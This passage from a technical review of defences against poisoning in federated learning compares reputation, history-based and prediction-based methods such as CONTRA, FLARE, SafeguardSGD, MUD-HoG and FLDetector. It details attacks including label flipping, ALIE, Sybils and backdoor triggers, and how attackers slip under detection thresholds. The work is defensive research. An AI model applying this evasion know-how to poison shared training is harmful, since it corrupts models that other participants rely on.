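The tests used four datasets with 10 or 100 clients, of which 30% were faulty or malicious. On MNIST with ten clients, three attackers labelled all their images as 0. The test error was 3.0% with the new method, 11.6% with the median and 79.0% with MultiKrum. The server blocked every bad client on three of the datasets. On the fourth, CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it blocked few of the clients whose images contained added noise, but these clients did not measurably harm the model.

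These tests split the data evenly among the clients, so a client that differed from the average really was suspect. They also show little about whether the record improved accuracy, because the server had already discarded the bad models in each round. Blocking clients mainly saved work, reducing communication by 28.5% when attackers sent random noise.

### Paying clients in model quality

Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, proposed giving better models to clients that contribute more. The server scales all updates to the same length, weights each by the client's reputation and adds them up. It then scores each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and this sum, and updates the client's reputation using a moving average with γ = 0.95. Reputations add up to 1, and the server permanently removes any client whose reputation falls below 1/(3*N*),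 a third of an equal share among *N* clients. The client with the highest reputation downloads the whole combined update, while a client with half that reputation gets only the half of the parameters with the largest changes.

In tests on MNIST, the server took at most five rounds to remove clients that uploaded random numbers, but it did not reliably identify attackers that labelled 1s as 7s. Xu and Lyu suggest that clients mislabelling one of the ten digits still send mostly useful updates, and they found such attackers hard to tell from honest clients with small or poor datasets.

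With 11 of these attackers and ten honest clients, the attack rate on the honest clients' models was 0%, compared with 48.6% under plain averaging. Further runs with five honest clients and two, five or ten attackers showed that the rate was low because the server had expelled the honest clients, leaving them to train alone. In almost all of these runs, the honest clients' reputations fell below the threshold and the server kept the attackers.

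The design makes this kind of failure likely, because reputation determines the weights in the sum and the sum determines reputation. Once a group of similar clients is slightly closer to the sum than the others, its weight grows and the sum moves closer to it. A longer memory slows this process but does not reverse it.

### Similarity with a record: CONTRA

FoolsGold can mistake two honest clients with similar data for accomplices. In 2021 Awan, Luo and Li, in *CONTRA*, kept its comparison of clients in pairs but averaged over several matches and added a trust score. In each round the server takes these steps:

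1. It adds each participant's update to the client's update history and computes the cosine similarity between histories.
2. It calculates the client's alignment τ, the average of its *k* highest similarities. The operator sets *k* from an estimate of the number of attackers.
3. If τ is above a threshold, the server subtracts a fixed amount Δ from the client's trust score *r*. Otherwise it adds Δ. Scores start at 1, Δ is 0.1 for images, and the server divides all scores by the highest.
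4. It gives each client a selection probability *C* + λ*r*, where *C* is the fraction of clients that take part in a round and λ = *C*(1 − *C*).
5. It cuts the client's learning rate, which here means the weight of its update, to 1 − τ, and then applies FoolsGold's pardoning, rescaling and logit.

Averaging over *k* matches protects an honest client that closely resembles one other client. With *k* = 5, one similarity of 0.9 and four of 0.2 give an alignment of 0.34, whereas FoolsGold would start from 0.9. The averaging also protects a pair of Sybils. If their similarity is 0.98 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to everyone else, their alignment is only 0.28. The operator therefore needs to know roughly how many attackers there are to choose *k*, which FoolsGold does not require.

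With *C* = 0.1, the selection probability runs from 0.10 for a client with no trust to 0.19 for one with full trust. The published algorithm ranks clients by this probability and takes the highest, so *C* and λ don't affect the order. A client that has just gained 0.1 moves ahead of every client still waiting for its first turn. The server could then keep picking the same few clients, which would shut out some honest data along with the attackers. If the server instead drew clients at random with these probabilities, a distrusted client would still take part about half as often as a trusted one.

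Awan and colleagues first reran FoolsGold with ten honest MNIST clients and five attackers, using a more realistic division of the data. They drew each client's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter α controls how much clients differ. When α is near 0, each client holds a single class, and at 1,000 the data are almost IID. FoolsGold's accuracy was between 74.2% and 79.9%, compared with 90% for the same classifier without an attack. The attack rate never exceeded 3.1%, so most of the lost accuracy came from the defence, which Awan and colleagues found was penalising honest clients. It is unclear why FoolsGold reached 87.8% when every client had a uniform sample of all digits but 79.5% at α = 1,000, since the two divisions should be nearly the same.

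The main comparison used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10% of which took part in each round. α ranged from 0.05 to 1,000, and attackers made up 5% to 50% of clients. A third dataset, of consumer loans, had 50 clients, one for each US state. The attackers flipped the labels of one class. The table gives averages over all these conditions.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | FoolsGold: accuracy | CONTRA: accuracy | FoolsGold: attack rate | CONTRA: attack rate |
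|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 77.4% | 82.2% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Loans | 85% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Across the three datasets, FoolsGold had a mean accuracy of 76.3% and a mean attack rate of 3.2%, compared with 80.8% and 0.9% for CONTRA. CONTRA was more accurate in every setting, but it still lost about half as much accuracy as FoolsGold did. On MNIST, FoolsGold's average accuracy was barely above the 76.8% that Awan and colleagues measured for undefended averaging under attack.

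Results also depended on how similar the honest clients were. With 5% attackers on MNIST, CONTRA's accuracy was 89.5% at α = 10 but 76.0% at α = 0.05, where most clients hold very few classes. When a third of the clients were malicious and the data was nearly IID, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.5% as the share of clients taking part in each round rose from 10% to 40%. Awan and colleagues explain that each round then includes more honest clients that look alike, and the server penalises them.

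Another experiment tested a backdoor, a bright 4 × 4 pixel square in the corner of an image, with a third of the clients malicious. On MNIST, the backdoor succeeded 18% of the time against FoolsGold and 2.9% of the time against CONTRA. On the other two datasets, CONTRA kept the success rate below 2%.

CONTRA is weaker against a lone attacker. When the number of attackers fell from 20 to one, the attack rate rose from 1.9% to 8.4%, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 81.2%. Adding MultiKrum brought these figures to 2.7% and 84.9%. CONTRA's trust score cannot fix this weakness because it records the results of the same similarity checks that miss a lone attacker. The comparison with FoolsGold does not show how much the trust score contributes, since CONTRA also changed the similarity measure.

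### Combining several kinds of evidence: FLARE

A server that scores clients on several grounds might catch an attacker that passes any one test. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combined three scores (an unrelated defence from 2022 has the same name):

- Consistency: *r*₁(new) = 0.7 *r*₁(old) + 0.3 cos(Δ, *h*), where Δ is the client's update and *h* is a moving average of its own earlier ones.
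- Anomaly: *r*₂ = 1 if *d* ≤ 2.5, and *e*^(−0.5(*d* − 2.5)) otherwise. Here *d* is the update's distance from the round's mean, measured in standard deviations of each parameter.
- Participation: *r*₃ = 0.7*p* + 0.3 / (1 + *v*), where *p* is how often the client has recently taken part and *v* is the variance of its response times.

A client's reputation *R* is a weighted average of the three scores. The server gives more weight to a score if it varies widely between clients and separates those with poor records from the rest. It compares *R* with a threshold, Θ = 0.5 + 0.4 × (convergence) − 0.5 × (share of suspicious clients). Clients above Θ take part fully, those between Θ/2 and Θ count in proportion to *R*, and the server excludes those below Θ/2. Younesi and colleagues call this soft exclusion. The threshold drops when many clients look suspicious, so the server does not discard too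 much during an attack.

A client's reputation, *R*, starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a bad one. If the server caught every attack, a client that attacked in 30% of its rounds would slowly lose reputation, while one that attacked in 20% would slowly gain it. The published algorithm weakens this rule further because it recalculates *R* from the three scores whenever the client takes part again, overwriting the accumulated gains and losses.

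A client that poisons its data from the first round is consistent with its own past, so *r*₁ may not detect it. The anomaly score has a scaling problem, because the squared distances average roughly the number of parameters across the clients in a round. For the MNIST model, with 431,000 parameters, a typical honest client would have *d* ≈ 650 and an anomaly score of practically zero, unless the software rescales the distance in a way the formula omits.

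Younesi and colleagues ran 200 training rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with ten of the 100 clients taking part in each round. The table shows the accuracy when 20% of clients were malicious.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Enlarged updates | 91.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
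| Attacks in 30% of rounds | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
| ALIE | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

FLARE performed well against the first four attacks. In ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), colluding attackers estimate the spread of honest updates and send harmful updates within that spread. In statistical mimicry, which Younesi and colleagues designed, each attacker mixes its honest update with an imitation of the other updates and adds a small constant drift. FLARE still had the best or nearly the best accuracy of the eight methods compared, but a model with 29.3% accuracy on ten classes is of little use.

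They also removed the components one at a time. Removing soft exclusion lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average, and removing the rule that reputation falls faster than it rises lowered it by 4.5. Against the clients that attacked in 30% of rounds, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 87.0% to 80.2% without that rule. This is some of the more direct evidence that tracking a client's record helps.

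The evidence on detection is less clear. Younesi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, to measure how well FLARE identified malicious clients. These scores probably measure how well the model classified images instead, because they include 0.958 for a run with no malicious clients, and those for ALIE match the model's accuracy digit for digit.

### Comparing clients with others in the same round

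A server with its own test data can measure whether an update improves the model. But a simple check, such as Reject on Negative Influence, also penalises honest clients that hold only some of the classes. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) also uses test data, but compares each client with the others in its round.

The server holds 1,000 labelled images and measures the change in accuracy *g* that each update would cause by itself. It then computes

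*z* = (*g* − median) / *s*

where *s* is a measure of spread based on the median distance from the median. If the typical update lowers accuracy by two points and *s* is one point, an update that lowers it by three gets a *z* of only −1. A logistic function turns *z* into a utility score *A* between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for the median client. A quality score *D* measures how well the update's direction agrees with the coordinate-wise median of the round's updates, and falls if the update is more than 1.5 times the median length.

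The trust score also includes a moving average *M* of the client's utility scores, with a weight of 0.20 on the newest, and the share *U* of the last ten rounds in which the client took part:

*B* = 0.40*A* + 0.20*M* + 0.30*D* + 0.10*U*

*T* = *B* + 0.10 (1 − *B*) × max(0, *A* − *Ā*)

Here *Ā* is the client's recent average utility, so the second line gives a small bonus for improvement. Clients start with a trust score of 0.60, and trust falls by about 2% for each round a client is inactive. The server rejects an update if *z* is below −3.5 or *D* is below 0.55, and combines the rest using a trust-weighted trimmed mean. Shrestha had proposed trust decay and recovery in an earlier framework, *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026), but did not test them.

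Shrestha and Joshi tested the design on MNIST with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. They picked ten clients at random in each of 100 rounds. The malicious clients changed every label to the next digit throughout. All methods ran on the same five random divisions of the data.

| Method | Accuracy, α = 0.5 | Accuracy, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.5% | 89.4% |
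| Weighting by current utility only | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Weighting by trust | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| Weighting by trust, with screening | 98.4% | 95.3% |

At α = 0.5, screening rejected 95.8% of malicious updates and 9.7% of honest ones. At α = 0.1, it rejected 88.6% of malicious updates and 23.1% of honest ones. It also rejected about 10% of honest updates when nobody was attacking. Shrestha and Joshi argue that explicit rejection is still useful where an accepted update earns a reward. Their figures do not show whether the rejected honest updates came mainly from clients with unusual data, which would be the most worrying case.

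Weighting by trust was not visibly more accurate than weighting by the current round's utility alone, probably because these attackers were easy to recognise in a single round. Under the formulas, past behaviour also has little lasting effect on trust. An attacker with a trust score near zero that sends one ordinary honest update (*A* = 0.5, *D* = 0.6, *U* = 0.2) rises to about 0.45, while an honest client sending the same update would have 0.50. The decay for inactivity disappears as soon as the client takes part again, since the server calculates *T* without using its previous value. Shrestha and Joshi selected clients at random, so the decay could not have affected the model in their experiment.

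### How the designs differ

| Design | What the server judges | How trust falls and returns | Where newcomers start | What the server must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-González and colleagues | Similarity to the average model | By counting verdicts, all weighted equally; blocking is permanent | 0.5 | Each client's model and dataset size |
| Xu and Lyu | Similarity to the combined update | Equally fast, half the gap in 13 or 14 rounds; removal is permanent | No rule for late arrivals | Each client's update |
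| CONTRA | Average of the *k* closest matches with other clients | Down 0.1 or up 0.1 per round | 1 | Each client's update history and the likely number of attackers |
| FLARE | Consistency, anomaly and participation | Down 0.15 or up 0.05 per round | 0.5 | Each client's update and response times |
| Shrestha and Joshi | Effect on accuracy and agreement with the round's median | Mostly within one round, either way | 0.60 | Each client's update and 1,000 labelled images |

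All five defences need to link updates to lasting identities. Younesi and colleagues assume that clients cannot forge identities, and Shrestha and Joshi assume that the server has authenticated them, so neither tested an adversary who could create identities freely.

Except for CONTRA, these designs also depend on an honest majority, which FoolsGold did not, because they judge clients at least partly against an average or median of the updates. Honest clients can be a majority of the federation but a minority in some rounds. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, the attackers outnumber the honest clients in about 4% of rounds. Scores based on many past rounds can tolerate a few resulting errors, unlike scores that the server largely recalculates each round.

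## Judging a client against accumulated and predicted updates

A trust score keeps only a verdict on each update, and the server then discards the update itself. An attacker that knows the test can send only updates that pass it, keeping a perfect score while pushing the model the same way in every round. Keeping only verdicts also loses information about attackers that don't try to evade the test. For example, the earlier attacker shifts one parameter by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and its summed updates stand out by two standard deviations after 400 rounds. If the server instead flagged each value more than two standard deviations above the average, an honest client would have about nine flags after those rounds and the attacker between 11 and 12, but chance alone moves these counts by about three.

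The best reason to keep a client's past updates is that their sum can expose an attacker whose individual updates look harmless. The final model is the initial model plus everything the server added to it, so a client that wants to move the model far in one direction has to send updates with a large sum in that direction. It could keep the sum small by reversing its earlier updates, but that would largely undo their effect.

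### What a server without memory cannot do

A theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues about methods without memory makes part of this argument precise. They assume *n* clients share one smooth loss function, and in each round every client computes a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The server moves the model in the opposite direction. Honest gradients are independent and correct on average, with variance at most σ², so the data are effectively IID. A fraction δ of the clients is malicious. The same clients are malicious in every round, and they know everything the others compute and can send anything.

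For every method that ignores clients' names, some training problem leaves a lasting error of at least a constant times δσ²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The error is the gap between the expected loss after *t* rounds and the lowest possible loss. The proof requires δ*n* ≥ 4(1 + ln *t*). With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, the proof covers the first 665 rounds, and longer training requires only slightly more clients.

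The proof constructs two cases that such a method cannot tell apart. The model has a single parameter *x*, and *p* = δ/6.

- **Everyone is honest.** The loss is μ*x*²/2 − *Gx*, with its minimum at *x* = *G*/μ. In each round, a client has probability *p* of drawing a rare example, which gives the gradient μ*x* − σ/√*p*. Otherwise its gradient is μ*x*. With *G* = σ√*p*, these gradients are correct on average.
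- **Some clients are malicious.** The loss is μ*x*²/2, with its minimum at 0, and every honest client sends μ*x*. In each round, some of the malicious clients send μ*x* − σ/√*p*, in the same numbers as if they had drawn rare examples.

If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, *p* is 5%, so about five of the 100 gradients in a round are unusual in both cases. The server should use them if every client is honest and ignore them if they come from attackers. But with probability at least one half, it receives the same collection of gradients in both cases throughout training, so any method that ignores which client sent each gradient must fail in at least one of them.

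The problem is easy if the server knows which client sent each gradient. After 100 rounds with only honest clients, each of the 100 clients has sent about five unusual gradients. After the same number of rounds under attack, the 30 malicious clients have sent about 17 each and the others none.

The theorem shows that every such method does badly on at least one problem, though not necessarily in every training run. It also applies to the single-round version of FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

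### Letting clients carry the memory

Karimireddy and colleagues answer the theorem with worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient *g*ᵢ, each client sends a moving average:

*m*ᵢ(new) = β *m*ᵢ(old) + (1 − β) *g*ᵢ

If the model changes slowly, averaging a client's updates over time reduces the noise but leaves a constant push at full size. The noise's standard deviation falls to about 23% of its original value with β = 0.9, and to about 7% with β = 0.99. A push of 0.3 standard deviations, the size that defeated the median and Krum in the experiment by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, is then 1.3 times the remaining noise's standard deviation with β = 0.9 and 4.2 times with β = 0.99. In the second case, a robust aggregation rule can detect the push within one round.

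The proof shows that the average squared gradient now shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to √(σ²(1/*n* + δ)/*T*) after *T* rounds. Malicious clients can slow training but no longer leave a permanent error. The proof requires the aggregation rule to meet a formal standard of robustness, which Krum and the median do not meet in general. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore proposed centred clipping, in which the server measures each client's deviation from the previous round's result, shortens any deviation that exceeds a set length, and adds the average deviation to that result. Their proof for this rule covers at most 10% malicious clients. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five or 11 of them malicious, momentum generally improved every rule they tried.

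*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* describes momentum as the leading approach when the malicious clients stay the same. Momentum does not score or exclude clients, and the server stores no vectors for individual clients. It suits hospitals that take part in every round, but a phone that joins one round in several hundred would send an average dominated by gradients from long-outdated models.

### Excluding clients whose sums drift: SafeguardSGD

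SafeguardSGD, the method by Allen-Zhu and colleagues that kept about 92% accuracy in that experiment, keeps the sums on the server and uses them to exclude clients. In each round the server takes these steps:

1. It adds each client's gradient, divided by the number of clients still accepted, to that client's running sum.
2. It finds a reference client whose sum lies within a distance *D* of the sums of more than half of all clients.
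3. It permanently excludes every client whose sum is more than 2*D* from the reference.
4. It averages the gradients of the remaining clients and updates the model.

The server sets *D* large enough that any two honest sums almost certainly lie within *D* of each other. Honest clients are then safe even if the reference client is malicious. More than half of the clients lie within *D* of the reference, so at least one of them is honest. Every other honest client lies within *D* of that honest client, and therefore within 2*D* of the reference.

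The threshold grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so a constant push eventually exceeds it. An attacker can stay below the threshold, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that such an attacker has only a small effect on convergence. The server runs the check over a short and a long window, restarting each sum when its window ends. The proof relies on the short window to show that the loss keeps falling and on the long one to show that training does not stall at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

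The guarantee requires fewer than half the clients to be malicious and their identities to stay fixed. All honest gradients must come from the same distribution, with noise of limited length. Karimireddy and colleagues objected that this limit rules out even Gaussian noise, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that a weaker condition, under which large deviations only have to be rare, gives nearly the same result. Requiring identical distributions is a bigger obstacle in federated learning. The summed gradients of an honest client with unusual data drift as steadily as an attacker's, so the server will exclude that client if the window is long enough.

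Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. Four of ten clients reversed their gradients and scaled them down to 60% of their length, which was just small enough that the server excluded none of them. Even so, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.7% to 89.3%. At 70%, the server began to exclude some of the attackers and accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 60% attack did more damage, leaving accuracy at 60%, compared with 68% under the attack that shifts the average by 0.3 standard deviations. In these experiments, the server set its thresholds after a trial run on a client known to be honest, which a real federation may not have.

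*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) tested SafeguardSGD on heart recordings from five hospitals. Without an attack, SafeguardSGD reached an F1 score of 0.82 for detecting atrial fibrillation. When two of the five clients used ALIE, the score fell to 0.12, the same as with no defence. Centred clipping fell from 0.77 to 0.15, but mixing clients' updates before clipping raised its score under attack to 0.59. The best of the paper's new methods scored 0.77, but its server held 100 public heart recordings for checking updates.

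SafeguardSGD failed in that test even though most clients were honest, as the method requires. However, data probably differed between the hospitals, which its guarantee does not allow, and Molodtsov and colleagues found the method sensitive to its settings. Several of its other failures in the study are weaker evidence against it, because most clients in those tests were malicious.

### Short and long histories: MUD-HoG

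SafeguardSGD applies the same test to every kind of attacker. In *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022) presented MUD-HoG, which uses different records of a client's gradients to detect different attacks. They also wanted to distinguish attackers from unreliable clients, which are honest but have poor data, such as blurred photographs, and can still send useful updates.

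The server keeps two records of each client. The short history is the average of its last *l* updates, which smooths out the noise of single rounds. The long history is the sum of all its updates, the same quantity that FoolsGold compares. The server stores only the last *l* updates and the sum, or *l* + 1 vectors per client, however long training lasts. With *l* = 3, the value Gupta and colleagues used, this takes about 2 GB per client for VGGNet11, which has 128 million parameters of four bytes each.

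After three rounds without checks, the server runs its tests in a fixed order and leaves out the attackers it has found before moving on:

1. **Reversed updates.** It takes the median of all short histories and flags any client whose short history has a negative cosine similarity to it.
2. **Added noise.** It clusters the remaining short histories by density. The smaller group should contain both noisy attackers and unreliable clients. The server sorts these by their distance from the median of the larger group, finds the widest gap and flags the clients beyond it.
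3. **Flipped labels.** It divides the remaining long histories into two clusters and flags everyone in the smaller one.
4. **Unreliable data.** It compares the remaining short histories with their median by cosine similarity, finds the widest gap again and classes the clients on the far side as unreliable. Their updates count at half weight.

A client has to fail in two consecutive rounds before the server makes a firm decision about it. The server screens out reversed and very noisy updates before the clustering that looks for flipped labels, because a few of them could otherwise dominate the clustering.

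Gupta and colleagues tested MUD-HoG with 40 clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), using moderately non-IID data. They raised the share of malicious clients from 12.5% to 47.5%, always with a mix of attackers that reversed updates, added noise or flipped labels. Over this range, MUD-HoG lost about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and between 0.7 and 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. The geometric median, a robust aggregation rule that doesn't use past updates, lost between 9 and 13 points.

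These results are less impressive than they seem. At the 47.5% level, eight of the 19 attackers flipped labels, six added noise and five reversed their updates, so the largest group with a common aim made up only a fifth of the federation. Rules without memory also coped well. MUD-HoG beat the second-best method by at most 1.3 points on MNIST, where that method was MultiKrum, and by at most 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, where it was the median.

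With 27.5% malicious clients, the server identified the reversed and noisy updates in round 4, the earliest possible, and the flipped labels between rounds 4 and 6. Gupta and colleagues' measure of detection does not count honest clients that the server wrongly flagged. This omission is serious because the published test for flipped labels always divides the clients into two clusters and flags the smaller one, so a federation with no such attackers would still lose some honest clients. The experiments did not test this case, since each included at least three such attackers.

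Gupta and colleagues also assume that malicious clients are "persistent, meaning that they attack in every round." They suggest that the long history would expose attackers that behave well in some rounds, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that stealthier attacks may escape detection, and they did not design MUD-HoG to stop backdoors.

### Predicting the next update: FLDetector

The server cannot tell a steady attack from consistently unusual data by summing a client's updates. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tried to avoid this problem by comparing each client's updates with its own earlier ones. An honest client's update changes between rounds because the global model has changed. The server knows exactly how the model changed, so it can estimate what the client should send next.

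Here the update is the gradient itself. For an honest client *i* that uses all its data, the mean value theorem gives

*g*ᵢ,ₜ = *g*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *H*ᵢ,ₜ (*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁)

where *H*ᵢ,ₜ is a matrix describing how the client's gradient responds to changes in the model (its averaged Hessian). The server cannot compute this matrix without the client's data. It uses a single estimate *Ĥ*ₜ for everyone instead, which a standard method called L-BFGS derives from the last *N* changes in the global model and in the combined update. The prediction is

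*ĝ*ᵢ,ₜ = *g*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *Ĥ*ₜ (*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁)

The server measures the distance between each client's predicted update and the update it receives, then divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round. A client's suspicion score is the average of these normalised distances over the last *N* rounds, with *N* = 10 by default. The server then uses the Gap statistic, a test for the number of clusters, to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two clusters, removes the cluster with the higher scores and restarts training.

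A one-parameter example shows what this method can and cannot detect. Suppose the shared estimate *Ĥ* is 2 and the model's parameter has fallen from 1.0 to 0.9, so the server predicts that every update will fall by 0.2.

| Client | Previous update | Predicted | Received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical data | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Honest, unusual data but the same curvature | −8.0 | −8.2 | −8.2 | 0 |
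| Honest, three times the curvature | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Attacker that reverses its update | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.8 | 0.4 |
| Attacker that always adds 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

The honest client with updates near −8 would stand out in any comparison of sums, but it has no prediction error. Unusual data produce an error only if they make the client's gradient respond differently to changes in the model, as with the third client, whose error matches the attacker's. However, the attacker that adds the same amount in every round also has no error, because that amount appears in both the previous update and the new one and cancels out. FLDetector therefore misses this attack, which SafeguardSGD was designed to catch. By the same reasoning, a client that trains correctly on mislabelled data should be as predictable as an honest one, unless it also enlarges its updates.

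Zhang and colleagues prove that honest clients have lower expected suspicion scores than attackers, but only for IID data, plain averaging, a small learning rate and attackers that exactly reverse their updates in every round.

The experiments with FLDetector went well beyond these conditions. They used 100 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. In each experiment, 28% of the clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round. On FEMNIST, FLDetector detected every malicious client under all four attacks and all four aggregation rules. It wrongly flagged up to 20% of honest clients under plain averaging, but no more than 3% under Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. The hardest case was the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, where FLDetector missed 36% of malicious clients and flagged 14% of honest ones.

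Removing the clients that FLDetector flagged often protected the model. On CIFAR-10, an untargeted attack cut the accuracy of a model trained with median aggregation from 65.8% to 27.8%, and FLDetector restored it to 65.9%. It also reduced the success rate of an ALIE backdoor from 95.2% to 1.8%. But plain averaging remained unsafe. On MNIST, FLDetector missed 11% of the clients that planted a backdoor and multiplied their updates by 100, and the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time.

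Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that used only the length of each update. Against the enlarged updates on CIFAR-10, it classified 96% to 100% of clients correctly, compared with 88% to 100% for FLDetector, so prediction was hardly necessary there. Against ALIE and the untargeted attack, it classified at most 77% correctly, compared with at least 80% for FLDetector.

### Later tests of FLDetector

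*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested FLDetector on five image datasets with 30% malicious clients. The table shows the percentage of clients FLDetector classified correctly, averaged over all rounds. STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet contain colour photographs. In a distributed backdoor attack, each attacker plants one part of the trigger pattern.

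| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 52 | 63 | 59 | 68 |
| Untargeted | 96 | 99 | 93 | 79 | 83 |
| Enlarged backdoor updates | 100 | 94 | 90 | 79 | 84 |
| Distributed backdoor | 89 | 90 | 91 | 79 | 87 |
| Untargeted and distributed backdoor | 87 | 91 | 89 | 70 | 84 |
| Enlarged and distributed backdoor | 69 | 70 | 88 | 75 | 83 |
| Adaptive | 85 | 78 | 83 | 82 | 75 |

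Calling every client honest would be 70% accurate under attack, and FLDetector did no better than that in three cases. It did worst when there was no attack, flagging between 32% and 48% of honest clients. Zhang and colleagues had reported detection rates only for federations under attack. Their design also makes false alarms more harmful, because the server checks for two clusters in every round and removes clients the first time it finds them.

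Part of the cause may be that the server stretches the suspicion scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 before clustering them. Differences between honest clients then look as large as differences between honest clients and attackers. The learning rate may matter too, since the prediction works best when the model moves in small steps. Dou and colleagues started at 0.15 on CIFAR-10, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 0.001.

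Dou and colleagues compared FLDetector with their own method, SafeFL, which keeps no record of individual clients. SafeFL's server stores the first 25 or 30 global models and constructs 100 artificial training examples that would reproduce the changes between them. It then measures each client's loss on these examples. The better of SafeFL's two versions clusters the losses and treats the clients in the largest cluster as honest. This version classified at least 94% of clients correctly in every test, including tests without an attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that FLDetector was inaccurate in many cases, and attributes this to non-IID data, which make honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart.

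*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers as FLDetector, was designed to repair a poisoned model by retraining it without the malicious clients, using predicted updates in place of most new ones. When the predictions relied on one shared matrix for all clients, as they do in FLDetector, the repaired model could be little better than random guessing, so FedRecover estimates a separate matrix for each client. Detection can tolerate less accurate predictions because the server only needs prediction errors to be larger for attackers than for honest clients, whereas in retraining the errors build up from round to round.

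Any detector that needs many updates tends to act after the model is poisoned, so the model then has to be repaired. FLDetector restarts training from scratch, which makes every honest client repeat its work. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to repair the model with less work from clients. In one test on MNIST, 40 malicious clients had planted a backdoor that always worked. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, as full retraining did, and saved the clients 88% of the computation and communication on average. For this, the server has to store every client's update from every round, far more than the *l* + 1 vectors per client that MUD-HoG keeps.

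## Telling clients apart with contrastive embeddings

FoolsGold, SafeguardSGD and MUD-HoG compare updates using a distance or similarity that their designers chose in advance. A server can instead train a small neural network (an encoder) to turn each update into a vector (an embedding), and then compare the embeddings. In contrastive learning, the encoder learns to place paired inputs close together and other inputs far apart, without anyone having to label updates as honest or malicious.

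### Why a server might learn its own comparison

Cosine similarity treats every parameter equally, so it can miss an attack confined to a few of them. Suppose two Sybils make the same change to 1,000 parameters of a million-parameter model. If this change accounts for 5% of each update's squared length and the rest is independent noise, their cosine similarity is only about 0.05. Over the 1,000 parameters alone, it would be about 0.98. FoolsGold's importance filter identifies such parameters only in the output layer. An encoder could in principle learn which parameters to emphasise in any layer, and which combinations of them matter.

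Attackers can also prepare for a fixed measure. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) argue in *Defending the Edge* that attackers can adjust their updates to satisfy any single measure while keeping the attack effective. An encoder that the server retrains every few rounds is harder to prepare for, at least if attackers cannot get a copy.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to tell examples apart, but the differences it learns may not be the ones that separate honest clients from malicious ones. An honest client with unusual data is also easy to tell apart from the others.

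### The contrastive loss

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *FLGuard*, train their encoders with a loss called NT-Xent (normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy). The server makes two slightly altered copies of each update in a batch. The two copies of one update form a positive pair, while copies of different updates form negative pairs. The loss for each copy is

loss = −ln ( *e*^(*s*₊/τ) / Σ *e*^(*s*/τ) )

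Here *s*₊ is the copy's cosine similarity to its partner, and the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest matches. The loss approaches zero when the partner accounts for nearly the whole sum.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and a copy has similarities of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and 0.2 to two negatives. A Sybil's near-identical update then joins the batch as a third negative.

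| Compared with | Similarity | *e*^(*s*/0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Its partner | 0.9 | 6.05 |
| First negative | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| Second negative | 0.2 | 1.49 |
| Sybil clone | 0.9 | 6.05 |

Without the clone, the partner accounts for 6.05 / 8.76 = 0.69 of the sum, and the loss is about 0.37. With the clone, its share falls to 6.05 / 14.81 = 0.41, and the loss rises to about 0.90. If the encoder changes so that the clone's similarity drops to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.53, so training pushes clones apart.

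### Whether this hides Sybils

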